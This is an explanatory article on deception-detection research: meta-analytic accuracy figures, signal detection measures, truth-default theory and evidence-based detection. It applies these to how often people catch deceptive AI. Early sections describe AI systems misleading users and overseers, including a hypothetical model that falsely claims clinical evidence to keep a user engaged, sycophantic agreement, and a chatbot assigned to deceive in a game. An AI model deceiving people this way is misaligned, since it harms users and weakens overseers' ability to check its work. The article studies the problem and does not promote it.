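# Why laboratory deception-detection rates may overstate how often people catch deceptive AI

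## How detection rates are measured and what they mean

Deception detection is the study of how well people can tell deceptive messages from honest ones. Psychologists and communication researchers have run experiments on it since the 1940s, nearly all of them with human liars, and some researchers now put AI systems in the liar's place. Output from chatbots and other AI systems sometimes misleads users and overseers, the people whose job includes checking an AI system's work or conduct. The resulting harm depends partly on how often somebody notices.

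Laboratory experiments measure how often participants identify deception under test conditions, while the catch rate is the share of deceptive acts in real use that someone detects, at the time or later. For example, *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detective game in which players knew that exactly one of two chatbots had permission to deceive them. They identified it in 56.6% of sessions, but this doesn't imply that people would catch somewhat more than half of the deceptive AI they meet. The two rates differ for both arithmetic and psychological reasons.

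### Lying, misleading and strategic deception

A person who lies knows the truth and says something else, hoping others will believe it. An AI system can produce false statements without doing this. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, give the example of a language model that falsely claims there is strong clinical evidence for a supplement as a treatment for anxiety. The same sentence could have any of three origins. The model may lack good information and fill the gap with plausible text, which researchers call hallucination. It may be agreeing with a user who seemed to believe in the supplement, because training rewarded agreement (sycophancy). Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief serves.

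Shi and colleagues use "deception" for any AI output or action that gives people a false belief, whether or not the system aimed to do so. A more cautious term for this is "misleading AI behaviour". A deceptive AI, more narrowly, is a system whose misleading behaviour serves a goal that someone gave it or that it acquired. For strategic deception, Shi and colleagues want evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading the recipient as a way to advance that objective, and selects the output on that basis.

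Outputs alone rarely show which of these has happened. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) imagines a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it trades and conceals the trade. A researcher who scored only the transcripts would count this as deception, although the program doesn't select the falsehood for its effect on anyone. Shkolnikov also distinguishes deception that a prompt assigns from deception that originates in the model, and compares the assigned kind to a person reading a misleading script aloud. The listener may come away with a false belief, but the scriptwriter devised the strategy.

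Most evidence on human detection concerns plain lying by people, often at an experimenter's request. *RogueAI* concerns assigned deception, since the researchers wrote the instruction to deceive. Much of what misleads users in practice, such as invented citations, requires no goal. Evidence about people catching a model that deceives without being told to is scarce, because researchers would first have to establish that a model had done so, and Shkolnikov argues that several of the best-known demonstrations don't establish this.

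The origin of the claim matters for detection, even though it may hardly matter to the user who buys the supplement. Lie-detection research looks for differences in how people behave when they lie. If a false answer comes from a gap in a model's information, there may be no such difference to find, and only checking the facts would expose it. The standard experiments also give judges a statement to rate, so they are a poor guide to how often people notice a caveat that an AI system left out.

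### The standard experiment

Graham describes the usual procedure in *Deception detection research*. Researchers recruit senders, mostly college students, and have them make true and false statements, for example about a film they have just watched or what they did in a mock crime. Typically half of the statements are lies, and the researchers know which. They record the statements in writing, on audio or on video. They then show the recordings to judges and tell them that some of the messages are honest and some are not, without giving the proportion. The judges mark each message as a truth or a lie, and the researchers count the correct answers. This kind of experiment is a forewarned study, meaning that its participants know some of what they see may be deceptive.

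The main summary of this work is *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), which researchers still cite often. Bond and DePaulo pooled the English-language experiments they could find up to late summer 2005. The 206 documents, 73 of them unpublished, covered 24,483 judges and 6,651 messages from 4,435 senders. They left out studies in which the judges had special training, used a polygraph or a similar aid, or already knew the sender. In a typical study, 41 judges each assessed 16 messages, one from each of 16 senders, and a message lasted 52 seconds. Of the 384 groups of judges, 343 saw exactly half truths and half lies. Only about 12% of the groups had any special incentive to do well.

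On average the judges got 54% right, where guessing would give 50%. Group scores ranged from 31% to 73%, but fewer than one group in seven got above 60%, and the extreme scores came mostly from groups that had made few judgments. Bond and DePaulo point out that, relative to how much judges vary, the ability to separate lies from truths is a larger effect than about 60% of those that social psychologists study. They still consider it far too weak for practical use.

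The 54% figure combines accuracy on truths with accuracy on lies, which differ considerably. In the 207 groups for which Bond and DePaulo could separate the two, judges correctly classified 61.34% of the truths and 47.55% of the lies (the paper's abstract truncates these to 61% and 47%). They therefore did better than chance on truths and slightly worse than chance on lies. Researchers call this higher accuracy on truths the veracity effect. Truth bias, the tendency to judge messages honest more often than not, even when asked to assess them, would be expected to produce it. The judges called about 56% of the messages honest, although half were honest in nearly all the studies. Anyone who leans towards "honest" will be right more often when the message is honest, whatever their skill.

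In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) restate the two usual explanations for why people have so little skill at detecting lies. Most cues are only weakly connected with lying, and judges rely on nonverbal behaviour, which is among the least informative. Bond and DePaulo's comparisons give little reason to think people would do better with a chatbot's text, even though it contains no nonverbal behaviour to mislead them. Judges who read transcripts did better than those who saw silent video, but only about as well as those who heard the sender or both saw and heard them.

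Critics have long objected that students telling harmless lies on request are a poor model of real deceivers. Their objection concerns ecological validity, or how closely a study's conditions match those it is meant to inform. Graham, who defends the experiments, answers with studies of more serious lies. In one, the communication researcher Timothy Levine and colleagues had students play a trivia game for money. The experimenter left the room, and a partner secretly working for the researchers suggested looking up the answers. Some students cheated and then denied it in a recorded interview, on their own initiative and with something to lose. Levine also had several students who had not cheated record false confessions. Another 127 students watched a selection of the interviews and correctly judged about 56% of the honest denials, 53% of the dishonest denials, 95% of the true confessions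 and 12% of the false confessions. The average across the four types was again just over 54%.

Making the lies more realistic is a good answer to the complaint that they are trivial, but it doesn't change the judges' task. The students who watched Levine's recordings were still watching to decide who was lying.

### A worked example

Suppose a judge sees 100 deceptive and 100 honest messages and performs at Bond and DePaulo's averages. The judge calls 47 of the deceptive messages deceptive, so the hit rate is 47%. The judge also calls 39 of the honest messages deceptive, so the false alarm rate is 39%. Accuracy is the share of all judgments that are correct. The judge is right about 47 deceptive messages and 61 honest ones, or 108 out of 200, which gives an accuracy of 54%.

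None of these figures measures only the ability to tell lies from truths. A judge who calls every message a lie has a hit rate of 100% but cannot tell the two apart at all. *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis* (Zloteanu and Vuorre, 2024) therefore recommends signal detection theory, a framework from the study of perception. The theory assumes that every message gives the judge an impression of dishonesty, which varies in strength. Over many messages, the impressions from lies and the impressions from truths form two overlapping bell curves. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The threshold is how strong the impression must be before the judge calls a message a lie.

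Both quantities come straight from the hit rate and the false alarm rate. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate) = z(0.47) − z(0.39) = −0.08 − (−0.28) = 0.20

A d′ of zero means the judge cannot tell lies from truths. At 0.20, the two curves share roughly 92% of their area. Bond and DePaulo's own mean d′, calculated across the separate groups, is 0.24. Vuorre and Zloteanu's (2023) companion notebook, *A tutorial for deception detection analysis*, defines the threshold as minus half the sum of the two z values, which is about 0.18 in the example. A positive threshold means the judge is somewhat reluctant to say "lie".

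The notebook's practice data, which the two researchers simulated from a real experiment, show why it is worth separating judges' skill at detecting lies from their readiness to accuse. One judge caught 11 of 20 lies but also accused 12 of 20 truth-tellers, and so had a d′ slightly below zero. Another caught only 9 of 20 lies, and would rank lower on hits alone, but accused only 2 truth-tellers and had a d′ of 1.16.

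### Why "54% accurate" does not mean "catches 54% of lies"

In the worked example, the judge is 54% accurate and catches 47% of the lies. The gap between these two rates can be much larger than seven percentage points. The table below keeps discrimination fixed at the example's d′ of 0.20 and changes only the threshold.

| Threshold for calling a message deceptive | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy when half the messages are deceptive |
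|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 63% | 54% |
| As in the worked example | 47% | 39% | 54% |
| High | 20% | 15% | 53% |
| Very high | 5% | 3% | 51% |

The hit rate falls from 70% to 5% and accuracy falls by about three points. A judge who never called anything deceptive would catch no lies but still be 50% accurate, because half the messages are honest. Anyone who knows only that people in a study were "54% accurate" therefore knows very little about what share of the lies they caught.

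Accuracy is still useful as a rough measure of discrimination. Across Bond and DePaulo's groups, it correlates almost perfectly with d′ (r = 0.988). *How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results*, a reanalysis of fourteen experiments with 32,776 judgments, also found the two measures nearly interchangeable statistically, although they can lead to very different verbal descriptions of the results. These findings are consistent with the table. When half the messages are lies, accuracy hardly changes with the threshold, so it roughly tracks discrimination but is a bad measure of the hit rate.

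The threshold for calling a statement a lie varies. In Bond and DePaulo's data, groups that caught more lies tended to judge fewer truths correctly (r = −0.53). Bond and DePaulo conclude that the studies differ mostly in how suspicious the judges were, and much less in how well they could tell lies from truths. All of these judges knew to expect lies, so the experiments can't be used to determine how high the threshold is in people who haven't been told to expect them.

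### How ordinary use differs from the laboratory

In the standard experiment, judges are warned that messages may be deceptive and must answer "truth" or "lie" for each one. Both conditions are missing when a person uses an AI system at home or at work. Levine, in *When to believe lies*, holds that in most communication people do not consider the possibility of deception unless something triggers it, which is the central idea of truth-default theory. A chatbot user can also read an answer and move on without forming any view of its honesty. Bond and DePaulo suspected that, because experiments force a judgment, their 56% figure for "honest" judgments understates how far people presume honesty in daily life.

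Equal base rates are another artificial feature of laboratory studies. The base rate is the share of messages in a setting that are deceptive, and there is no reason to expect it to be 50% for an AI product. Changing it changes accuracy even when the judges stay the same. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), which reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data, calls the even split "ubiquitous". Laboratory judges also have nothing to do but detect lies, while a user who wants a working spreadsheet is concentrating on the spreadsheet. Bond and DePaulo cite an old proposal by the psychologists Ekman and Friesen that lying is especially hard when the target can concentrate on detecting it.

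The factors discussed so far suggest a lower catch rate in use, but experiments also remove things that help people detect lies. In the experiments, a judge must decide on the spot from the message alone. Bond and DePaulo note, in discussing the limits of their evidence, that people who describe how they discovered a lie outside the laboratory seldom mention the liar's behaviour at the time. They mention physical evidence or other people, and the discovery often took days, weeks or months. Users of AI systems can similarly open the cited source, run the code, or hear from a colleague that the figure was wrong. The catch rate counts detection by anyone at any time, so it can include a lie that every first reader believed.

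The effect of repeated contact is less clear. In experiments that compared the two conditions, judges who had some previous exposure to a sender were 55.9% accurate, against 52.3% for judges who had none. Someone who uses the same assistant every day might likewise learn what its bad answers look like. But familiarity also seems to increase trust. Across studies, judges with previous exposure called more messages honest. Judges who were themselves the sender's conversation partner, as a chatbot user always is, called about 65% of messages honest, against about 56% for outside observers. The 65% figure comes from only 13 groups, so the exact number should be treated with some caution.

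Some of these differences would make laboratory rates higher than real-world rates, and others would make them lower. There are three views of the laboratory rates, depending on how much weight each difference is given. The first is that they overstate how often people catch deception in the real world, because people who haven't been warned about it seldom consider it. The second is that they understate it, because experiments remove the evidence and time that people usually rely on to discover lies. The third is that people can distinguish deception from honesty about as well outside the laboratory as in it, but the catch rate changes with the threshold and base rate of the setting.

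## The case that laboratory rates overstate: people rarely judge honesty unless prompted

The view that laboratory rates are too high rests mainly on truth-default theory. Levine (2014), in *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)*, set out the theory in fourteen propositions about how people lie and how others find out. Levine's book *Duped* (2019) gives the full version and covers about 50 studies. The theory's important claim for catch rates is that people seldom wonder whether a message is honest. If so, most lies are never assessed by someone who is actively judging honesty, as participants in experiments are asked to do.

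### The truth-default state and how people leave it

Levine defines the truth-default state as a passive presumption of honesty. Usually, the possibility of deceit has not come to mind. People can also return to this state after a moment of doubt if they find too little evidence to support the doubt. *When to believe lies* uses its own readers as an example. Hardly anyone will have wondered whether the article's named author really wrote the book mentioned in it until the article raises the question.

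Truth bias differs from the truth-default state because it persists among judges who know that some of the messages are lies. Those judges are no longer in the truth-default state, since the experimenter has asked them about honesty. Like Bond and DePaulo, Levine expects people to believe a larger share of messages when nothing prompts them to consider honesty. On the web page *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine recalls being struck by an early experiment in which even the most suspicious participants believed more often than they doubted. Levine first attributed this to lazy thinking but later came to see it as useful. However, truth bias in warned judges is weak evidence for a default, because a rival account explains it as an informed guess by people who have little other information.

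Levine holds that people need a trigger to leave the truth-default state, and lists five kinds without claiming that the list is complete. The speaker may have an obvious reason to lie, or may seem dishonest. The message may contradict itself or conflict with something the recipient knows, or a third party may warn the recipient. In three experiments by Levine and colleagues on the effect of an obvious motive, participants believed nearly all confessions, since people seldom have a reason to confess falsely, but doubted denials more often. This would explain why the students who watched Levine's trivia-game interviews recognised only 12% of the false confessions, even though they were looking for lies.

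A strong enough trigger produces suspicion, which Levine treats as suspended belief. The suspicious person examines the message and looks for evidence, and concludes that the message is deceptive only if the evidence passes a higher threshold. Otherwise, the person eventually goes back to believing it. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for a sales total may find the figure oddly high, check one row of the spreadsheet, see that it is right and accept the rest. This process can also begin long after the message arrives.

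When researchers ask participants whether a statement is true or a lie, participants don't have to become suspicious on their own, so the hit rate measures only how often they catch lies once prompted.

### Why presuming honesty usually pays

Levine argues that believing others by default is useful, because people could hardly cooperate or learn from one another if they had to assess every message before relying on it. It is also usually safe, because most messages are honest. When Levine's collaborators surveyed a representative national sample of 1,000 people, the most common number of lies reported for the previous 24 hours was zero, and a few prolific liars told most of the reported lies. Levine proposes that deterrence protects people from deception with less effort than detection would, since parents, religions and legal systems all discourage lying. Some evolutionary theorists argue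 instead that humans must have evolved to detect lies because they evolved to tell them.

The communication researchers Hee Sun Park and Levine put the advantage into a formula, which Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, summarises:

accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies)

Someone who believes every message judges all the truths correctly and all the lies incorrectly, so they are 95% accurate if 5% of messages are lies. A judge who matches Bond and DePaulo's averages, 61% on truths and 47% on lies, would be only 60% accurate there. Believing everything is more accurate unless lies make up more than about 45% of messages. Few settings have that many lies, but in the standard experiment half the messages are lies, so the judge does better, by 54% to 50%.

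This calculation treats a missed lie and a false accusation as equally bad, which they often are not. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, therefore limits the case for trust to settings where most people are honest and being fooled does little harm, and argues that suspicion helps where deception is common or especially damaging. The person in the example is 95% accurate but catches none of the lies, so a default of trust can serve people well on average and still leave them with almost no protection against the rare deceptive message.

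### How often people think about honesty unprompted

To test whether the default exists, researchers need to learn what people are thinking without asking them about honesty. David Clare and Levine asked participants to list the thoughts a message had brought to mind, and coders counted those that mentioned truthfulness or deception. They published this work in a journal article, *Documenting the Truth-Default* (2019). Clare's doctoral dissertation, *Outcome Relevant Involvement as a Motivation for Spontaneous Veracity Judgment* (2014), which Levine supervised, gives figures for two experiments that appear to be the same ones.

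In both, participants heard someone answer 16 interview questions, sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. Some participants listed their thoughts before judging the speaker's honesty, and others listed them afterwards. The table shows the share of answers for which participants mentioned honesty.

| Experiment | Listed thoughts before any question about honesty | Listed thoughts after a question about honesty |
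|---|---|---|
| Taped interview, 72 participants | 4.23% | 23.93% |
| Face-to-face interview, 68 participants | Under 1% | 8.46% |

The coders counted remarks that the speaker seemed truthful as well as remarks that the speaker seemed to be lying, so the table must overstate how often people were suspicious. Asking people about honesty made thoughts about it more than five times as common. This is good evidence that the standard experiment creates much of the attention to honesty that it relies on.

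These percentages, though, refer to single answers, not people. Levine's 2014 summary reports that under 5% of *participants* mentioned honesty when unprompted, a much stronger claim than Clare's figures support. If each of 16 answers had an independent 4.23% chance of prompting a thought about honesty, about half of the participants would have had at least one such thought by the end. The share was probably smaller, because the thoughts probably clustered in a few wary people. Even so, the chance that someone thinks about honesty at some point in a long conversation could be much higher than the chance for a single message.

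In Clare's third experiment, 186 undergraduates watched a whole conversation, a ten-minute job interview, and then listed their thoughts. Across all conditions, 59.1% mentioned honesty at least once. But a third of the participants were told to watch for lies, and about half answered questions about honesty before listing their thoughts. Participants with neither prompt averaged 0.42 thoughts about honesty each, so at most about 42% of them listed any, even though a job applicant has an obvious motive to exaggerate.

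The same experiment tested whether people think harder about honesty when they have something at stake. Some participants believed the interviewee wanted a job as a research assistant, which would hardly affect them, while others believed the position was on a student advisory board, which might. The two groups listed similarly few thoughts about honesty, averaging 0.72 and 0.81. The test may have been weak, because even the second group rated the interview's relevance to their lives only around the middle of the scale. Telling participants to work out whether the interviewee was lying had a clearer effect, raising the average from 0.57 to 1.17. Clare considers this effect modest, given that nearly all of the research depends on that instruction.

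Thought lists tend to capture what people find striking and easy to put into words. Clare also gave participants a questionnaire about how much they had considered the interviewee's honesty. Those not told to look for lies averaged 5.26 on a seven-point scale, which suggests they had considered it a good deal. The questionnaire may have prompted the idea, or the lists may have missed many passing doubts. The two measures correlated at only 0.33, and Clare's data do not show which is more accurate. The rates in the table may therefore be too low.

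The default also seems to operate outside conversation. In *The truth-default and video clips*, Levine, Punyanunt-Carter and Moore (2020) showed each participant one of six videos, which included educational lectures, political speeches, an investigative news report and an absurd parody of one. Participants listed their thoughts, and software searched the lists for words related to deception. Only the parody produced much sign of disbelief, and even then some participants apparently took it seriously. A word search will miss doubts expressed in other terms, but the political speeches prompted surprisingly few explicit mentions of deception.

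Levine's boldest evidence comes from how experiments are run. Many studies use a confederate, a research assistant posing as another participant, like the partner who suggested cheating in the trivia game. Real participants almost never suspect the confederate. "Accuracy is near zero, not 54%," Levine writes in the 2021 commentary. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the 54% includes truths judged correctly, and people in laboratory studies detect only 47% of lies. Levine also gives no count of how many participants suspected something. Researchers work hard to make their cover stories convincing, and participants who had doubts may have kept them to themselves. The observation is best read as showing what happens when a competent deceiver gives people no trigger for suspicion, and many real deceivers are less competent.

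### What a warning changes

If people miss lies because they are not thinking about them, warning them should help. Steven McCornack, then Levine's professor, had this idea in the late 1980s. He and Levine tested it on 107 dating couples in *When lovers become leery* (McCornack and Levine, 1990), expecting moderate suspicion to make people better at detecting a partner's lies. They concluded that suspicion substantially improved accuracy under certain conditions. The warnings also reduced truth bias but did not eliminate it.

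Levine came to read these results differently about a decade later, after Park pointed out that researchers should analyse accuracy on truths and lies separately. Suspicion might make people call more messages deceptive, true or not, so they would catch more lies but also doubt more truths, and their average accuracy would change little. In 2011, Rachel Kim and Levine compared this "opposing effects" hypothesis with the older idea of an optimal level of suspicion. They induced three levels of suspicion in 91 participants, who judged taped interviews in which people denied cheating. The results fitted the opposing effects hypothesis better.

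Stel, Schwarz and colleagues (2020), who are outside Levine's group, reached a similar but more cautious conclusion in *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*. They reviewed the earlier experiments and found that suspicion consistently reduced truth bias, but its effect on accuracy varied, and several studies found little or none. They judge that suspicion often raises accuracy on lies and lowers it on truths, and point out that studies which did not separate the two could have missed these effects because they cancelled out.

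Stel and colleagues' own experiments suggest that distrust can do more harm than this. Participants who narrowed their eyes while watching videos, which was meant to induce distrust, rated truth-tellers as more deceitful than liars. If that result held generally, warnings would make people worse at telling lies from truths as well as quicker to accuse. Levine disputes the result in a 2021 commentary. He argues that the cues people wrongly rely on, such as averted eyes, carry almost no information, so relying on them more should push judgments towards chance rather than far below it. He suspects that the few people in the videos were unusual. Both sides agree that distrust makes people worse at recognising honest messages.

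Because these effects work in opposite directions, a warning can greatly inflate the hit rate in an experiment without researchers noticing it from the accuracy. Suppose that unwarned participants believe everything, and that a warning makes them perform like Bond and DePaulo's average judges. If half the messages are lies, the hit rate rises from zero to 47%, but accuracy rises only from 50% to 54%.

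Something similar happens in research on the illusory truth effect, the tendency to judge a claim as truer if one has encountered it before. Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020), in *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True*, found that the effect shrinks when people expect to encounter falsehoods. An experimenter who routinely warns participants about false claims will therefore underestimate how much repetition persuades people who haven't been warned. Participants in these studies judge claims rather than speakers, but the warning distorts the result in the same direction, by making them look less credulous than they would be without it.

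### Suspicion as a bottleneck

The argument can be written as a simple product:

catch rate at the time = probability that suspicion arises × hit rate once suspicious

Judges in Bond and DePaulo's review caught 47% of deceptive messages, but the experimenter had raised the question of honesty for every message. Suppose that people outside the laboratory catch deception only when a message makes them suspicious, and that they then perform as well as those judges. If 5% of deceptive messages make their recipients suspicious, people catch 0.05 × 0.47, or about 2%, of deceptive messages. If 20% do, people catch about 9%. On these assumptions, the laboratory hit rate is 20 times the real rate in the first example and five times in the second.

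The 5% and 20% rates of suspicion towards AI are assumed, not measured. The lower figure is close to Clare's result for taped interviews, where the speakers were human and the coders counted any thought about honesty. The higher figure allows for people who are considerably more wary.

Applying the 47% figure to people who become suspicious unprompted is also an assumption, since they differ from judges in an experiment. Their suspicion often comes from a contradiction or a conflict with known facts, which is itself evidence of a problem, and they may also be able to investigate. Both differences would raise the hit rate. But users don't have to give an answer as laboratory judges do, so someone with a vague doubt and a deadline can ignore it, which would lower the rate.

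These uncertainties matter less when suspicion is rare. If people become suspicious of only 5% of deceptive messages, they can catch no more than 5% at the time, even with perfect judgment once suspicious. Training them to judge better could raise the rate from about 2% to at most 5%. Making them suspicious four times as often would raise it to about 9% without improving their judgment, although they would probably doubt more honest messages too.

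The formula covers only what a recipient notices when receiving a single message, so it leaves out lies discovered later. An AI system that misleads the same user repeatedly gives that user many chances to become suspicious, and one well-founded suspicion can lead the user to re-examine all its earlier messages. The formula therefore supports the conclusion that laboratory rates overstate immediate detection much better than it supports any particular figure for the overall catch rate.

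### Whether the default covers machines

Nearly all of this evidence concerns human speakers, but *Automated Trust* (Levine, 2026) extends the theory to AI. It opens with students who used references that an AI system had invented, and argues that the same mechanism leaves people open to misinformation generally. Most information is accurate enough for people's purposes. Fact-checking is the best way to find out when it is not, but people do not consider whether something is true unless a trigger leads them to.

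Invented references fit the theory's account of triggers well. A typical one has a plausible title and authors, and the student sees no reason why a chatbot would want to make it up. It conflicts with reality, but the student can discover this only by looking it up, and has no reason to do so without a trigger. The student may therefore skip a check that takes a minute and would almost certainly expose the reference as invented.

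The example of invented references also stretches the theory. In 2014 Levine defined deception as intentionally misleading another person and counted an honest mistake as honest communication. A chatbot can invent references without any intention to mislead, so to cover them Levine has to move from a presumption that speakers are honest to a presumption that information is accurate. People might hold one presumption more firmly than the other. A user could be sure that a chatbot isn't trying to deceive them and still expect it to make mistakes.

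The most serious objection to extending the theory to AI comes from its own explanation of why people presume honesty. Levine argues that the presumption allowed humans to cooperate within groups, and that upbringing, religion and law kept lying rare enough to make it safe. None of this obviously applies to language models. People may have no comparable presumption about machines, or may have learned a weaker one. Widespread reports that chatbots make things up could also act as a standing third-party warning, one of the triggers Levine lists. If so, users of AI would be suspicious more often than Clare's participants were, and laboratory rates would overstate detection by less.

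There are still reasons to expect the default to carry over to chatbots. Levine drew partly on the psychologist Dan Gilbert's view that people believe incoming information first and reject it, if at all, in a further step, which would apply to information from any source. The theory also draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that people interpret what others say by assuming they are trying to be understood, and chatbot replies are built to be read this way. Participants in the video experiment showed little doubt even about recorded material from strangers. People can also know that chatbots make mistakes without wondering about the answer on the screen, just as, Levine claims, most people know that people lie but seldom think of it while listening.

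Even if people also believe AI by default, doing so may be less useful than it is with humans. Believing everything works well in human conversation because lies are relatively rare there. Whether it works with a given AI system depends on how often that system misleads people and how much harm results. Parents and priests discourage people from lying, but that has no bearing on either factor.

How often people judge an AI's honesty without being prompted probably varies between systems. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, conclude that trust in AI varies between systems, individuals and contexts. Surveys of trust in AI would not show how often people make this judgment unprompted, because a question about trust brings honesty to mind just as a truth-or-lie question does. A person could express strong distrust in a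 survey and then accept an AI's answers without considering whether they are honest.

A better test would repeat Clare's procedure with AI. Researchers would give everyone the same true and false answers, tell some people that a person wrote them and others that an AI system did, and collect their thoughts before mentioning honesty. Equally low rates of doubt in the two groups would support Levine's extension, while much more doubt about the answers labelled as AI would suggest that the label itself triggers doubt. Researchers would need to distinguish "this may be wrong" from "this may be meant to mislead me", because the first is enough to prompt a fact-check but only the second is suspicion of deceit. Covert experiments could then measure how often such doubts lead people to catch an AI system that misleads them, without warning, while they work on something else.

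## The case that laboratory rates understate: real detection relies on evidence and time

The suspicion formula leaves out lies that are discovered later. The standard experiment does too, because its judges can't phone a witness, look for a receipt or wait a month for more evidence. On the view that laboratory rates are too low, the 47% hit rate is therefore a minimum, because the judges had only the least informative evidence and people with better evidence should catch more lies.

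### How people find out about lies

In 2002 Park, Levine and three colleagues asked 202 students to recall a lie they had discovered and describe how they found out. *Deception Detection* (Buckley and Fränz, 2016) reproduces the breakdown of 194 answers. Of these students, 32% learned of the lie from a third party, 18% from physical evidence and 14% from a confession. Another 31% used a combination of methods. Only 2% relied on the liar's words or manner alone, and behaviour played a part in only about 11% of cases even with the combinations included. Most of the liars were friends, partners or relatives, and the students typically found out hours, weeks or months after the lie.

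In *New Approaches in Deception Detection II*, Masip and Herrero describe their own version of the study, with police officers and members of the public. Participants mostly cited behaviour when first asked how people can detect lies, but mostly cited evidence from outside the liar's behaviour when then asked how they had detected a particular lie. The officers differed little from the other participants, even when they described lies they had uncovered at work. Sánchez, Masip and Herrero (2021), in *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life*, cite a pooled analysis of four such studies, in which 82% of the reported clues came from outside the liar's behaviour and 17% from the behaviour.

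Some replications agree less closely with Park's results. Sánchez and Masip (2020), in *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?*, put similar questions to 70 students. Among those who described a single lie, 19% mentioned outside evidence when they stated their beliefs, and 73% did when they recalled the lie. But they still listed more behavioural clues (3.1 on average) than other clues (1.8). Buckley and Fränz found that 17% of 29 international military officers had relied on behaviour alone. These samples are small, but they suggest that Park's 2% is at the low end.

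The wording of Park's question may also have led people to mention evidence more often, because "how did you find out?" suits a lie that somebody has proved. In a later experiment, researchers asked some students about a lie they had discovered and others about a lie they had suspected. Behaviour alone was the basis given in 1% of answers about discovered lies and 43% of those about suspected lies. Odd behaviour may therefore prompt the search that turns up evidence, although nobody knows how many of these suspicions were justified.

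Sánchez and colleagues relied less on memory by having 25 college students fill in an online survey each time they caught someone lying to them face to face over ten weeks. The students reported 67 lies, and had suspected nothing before discovering 61% of them. Of the clues that exposed these unexpected lies, 83% came from outside the liar's behaviour. The researchers imagine a man whose girlfriend says she must spend the weekend studying, and who later sees a photograph of her at a party. He suspects nothing until he sees the picture, which also reveals the lie. This is a real difficulty for the bottleneck argument, since strong evidence can expose a lie to someone who was not looking for one.

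### What happens when experiments restore the evidence

Experiments can measure how much evidence improves judgment, which people's recollections can't. J. Pete Blair, Levine and Allison Shaw (2010) gave some judges recorded statements with background facts, and gave others only the statements. Useful background might contradict the speaker's claim or show that it departs from what normally happens. It might also be informative only in the particular case, such as the fact that money regularly goes missing from a company except when one employee is on holiday. Masip and Herrero report the averages from eight experiments. Without background, judges were right about 63% of truths and 52% of lies, or 57% overall. With it, they were right about 74% of truths and 75% of lies, or 75% overall.

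With background information, Blair's judges caught more lies and accused fewer honest speakers, whereas a warning usually reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Calculated from the averages, their ability to distinguish lies from truths (d′) is about 0.4 without background information and 1.3 with it, while their threshold for calling a statement a lie moves only slightly.

However, the judges had reason to suspect deception, because the researchers had asked them for "deception judgments", according to a passage quoted in Reid's *Research confirms detection of deception substantially better than chance* (2010), a notice from a firm that teaches interrogation. Background information can also push people towards accusation. O'Connor, Lyon and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond 50%*, found that adults detected children's lies better when they had information about the event and about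 possible coaching, but that specific details of the coaching biased them towards judging that a child was lying.

A speaker's motive can be even more revealing. Charles Bond and colleagues (2013) told some speakers that they would have to stare at a clock for 15 minutes if they told the truth, and told others that they would have to do so if they lied. Every speaker chose to avoid the clock. Observers who saw only each speaker's instructions judged 97% of speakers correctly, while those who saw only silent film judged 51% correctly. Observers who saw both were 76% accurate, so the film distracted them from an almost perfect clue. Real motives are seldom this decisive, but the result suggests that watching a liar closely can make people worse at detecting the lie.

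Interviewers can also draw out evidence. In the Strategic Use of Evidence technique, the interviewer asks for a free account, then asks questions about the existing evidence without revealing it until the end. A guilty suspect who doesn't know that the police have found his fingerprints in a victim's flat may deny ever having been there, while an innocent visitor will probably mention the visit. Maria Hartwig and colleagues trained 41 police recruits in the technique and compared them with 41 untrained recruits. Each recruit interviewed one suspect, and half of the suspects had committed a mock crime. The trained recruits were 85% accurate on both truths and lies, better than the usual laboratory result for either.

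A good question can help even when the interviewer has no evidence to withhold. The National Communication Association's *To Catch a Liar* (2009) describes two sets of interviews with students who had played Levine's trivia game. When the interviewer followed a denial with "Why should I believe you?", honest students struggled to answer and looked guilty. When the interviewer asked what the student's partner would say, honest students knew the answer and cheats did not.

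| What the researchers added | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Background facts for judges | 57% | 75% |
| The speaker's incentives, shown with silent film | 51% | 76% |
| Evidence held back until the end of an interview, for judges watching the recording | 43% | 62% |
| Training for interviewers in holding back evidence | 56% | 85% |
| A question about what the partner would say, in place of "Why should I believe you?" | 50% or less | 70% |

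Everyone who made these judgments knew they were assessing honesty. Accuracy also depends on the type of help people have. According to Levine's review, *Active Deception Detection* (2014), people who merely interact with a speaker or ask questions do no better than people who watch passively. Levine has also found a "probing effect", in which observers who hear someone question a speaker are more inclined to believe the answer but are no more accurate.

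Expert interviewers produced the highest figures. In the first experiment in *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014), one expert questioned 33 trivia players and made no mistakes about who had cheated. In the second, five other experts conducted 89 interviews and were 97.8% accurate about whether cheating had occurred. Students who watched the recordings were 79.1% accurate in the first experiment and 93.6% in the second.

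These figures are less remarkable than they look. *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic* (Jarrett, 2014) reports that only four of the first 33 players had cheated, and all four confessed. An interviewer who believed everyone would have been 88% accurate. In the second experiment, the experts obtained confessions in 34 of the 40 cases of cheating, so believing everyone who did not confess would have given 93% accuracy. The experts were mainly good at getting cheats to confess. That is a good way to catch a lie, but the results are little evidence of whether they could recognise a lie that the liar maintained. *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (Social Science Space, 2015), which summarises Levine's review, puts the accuracy of expert questioning at up to 77%.

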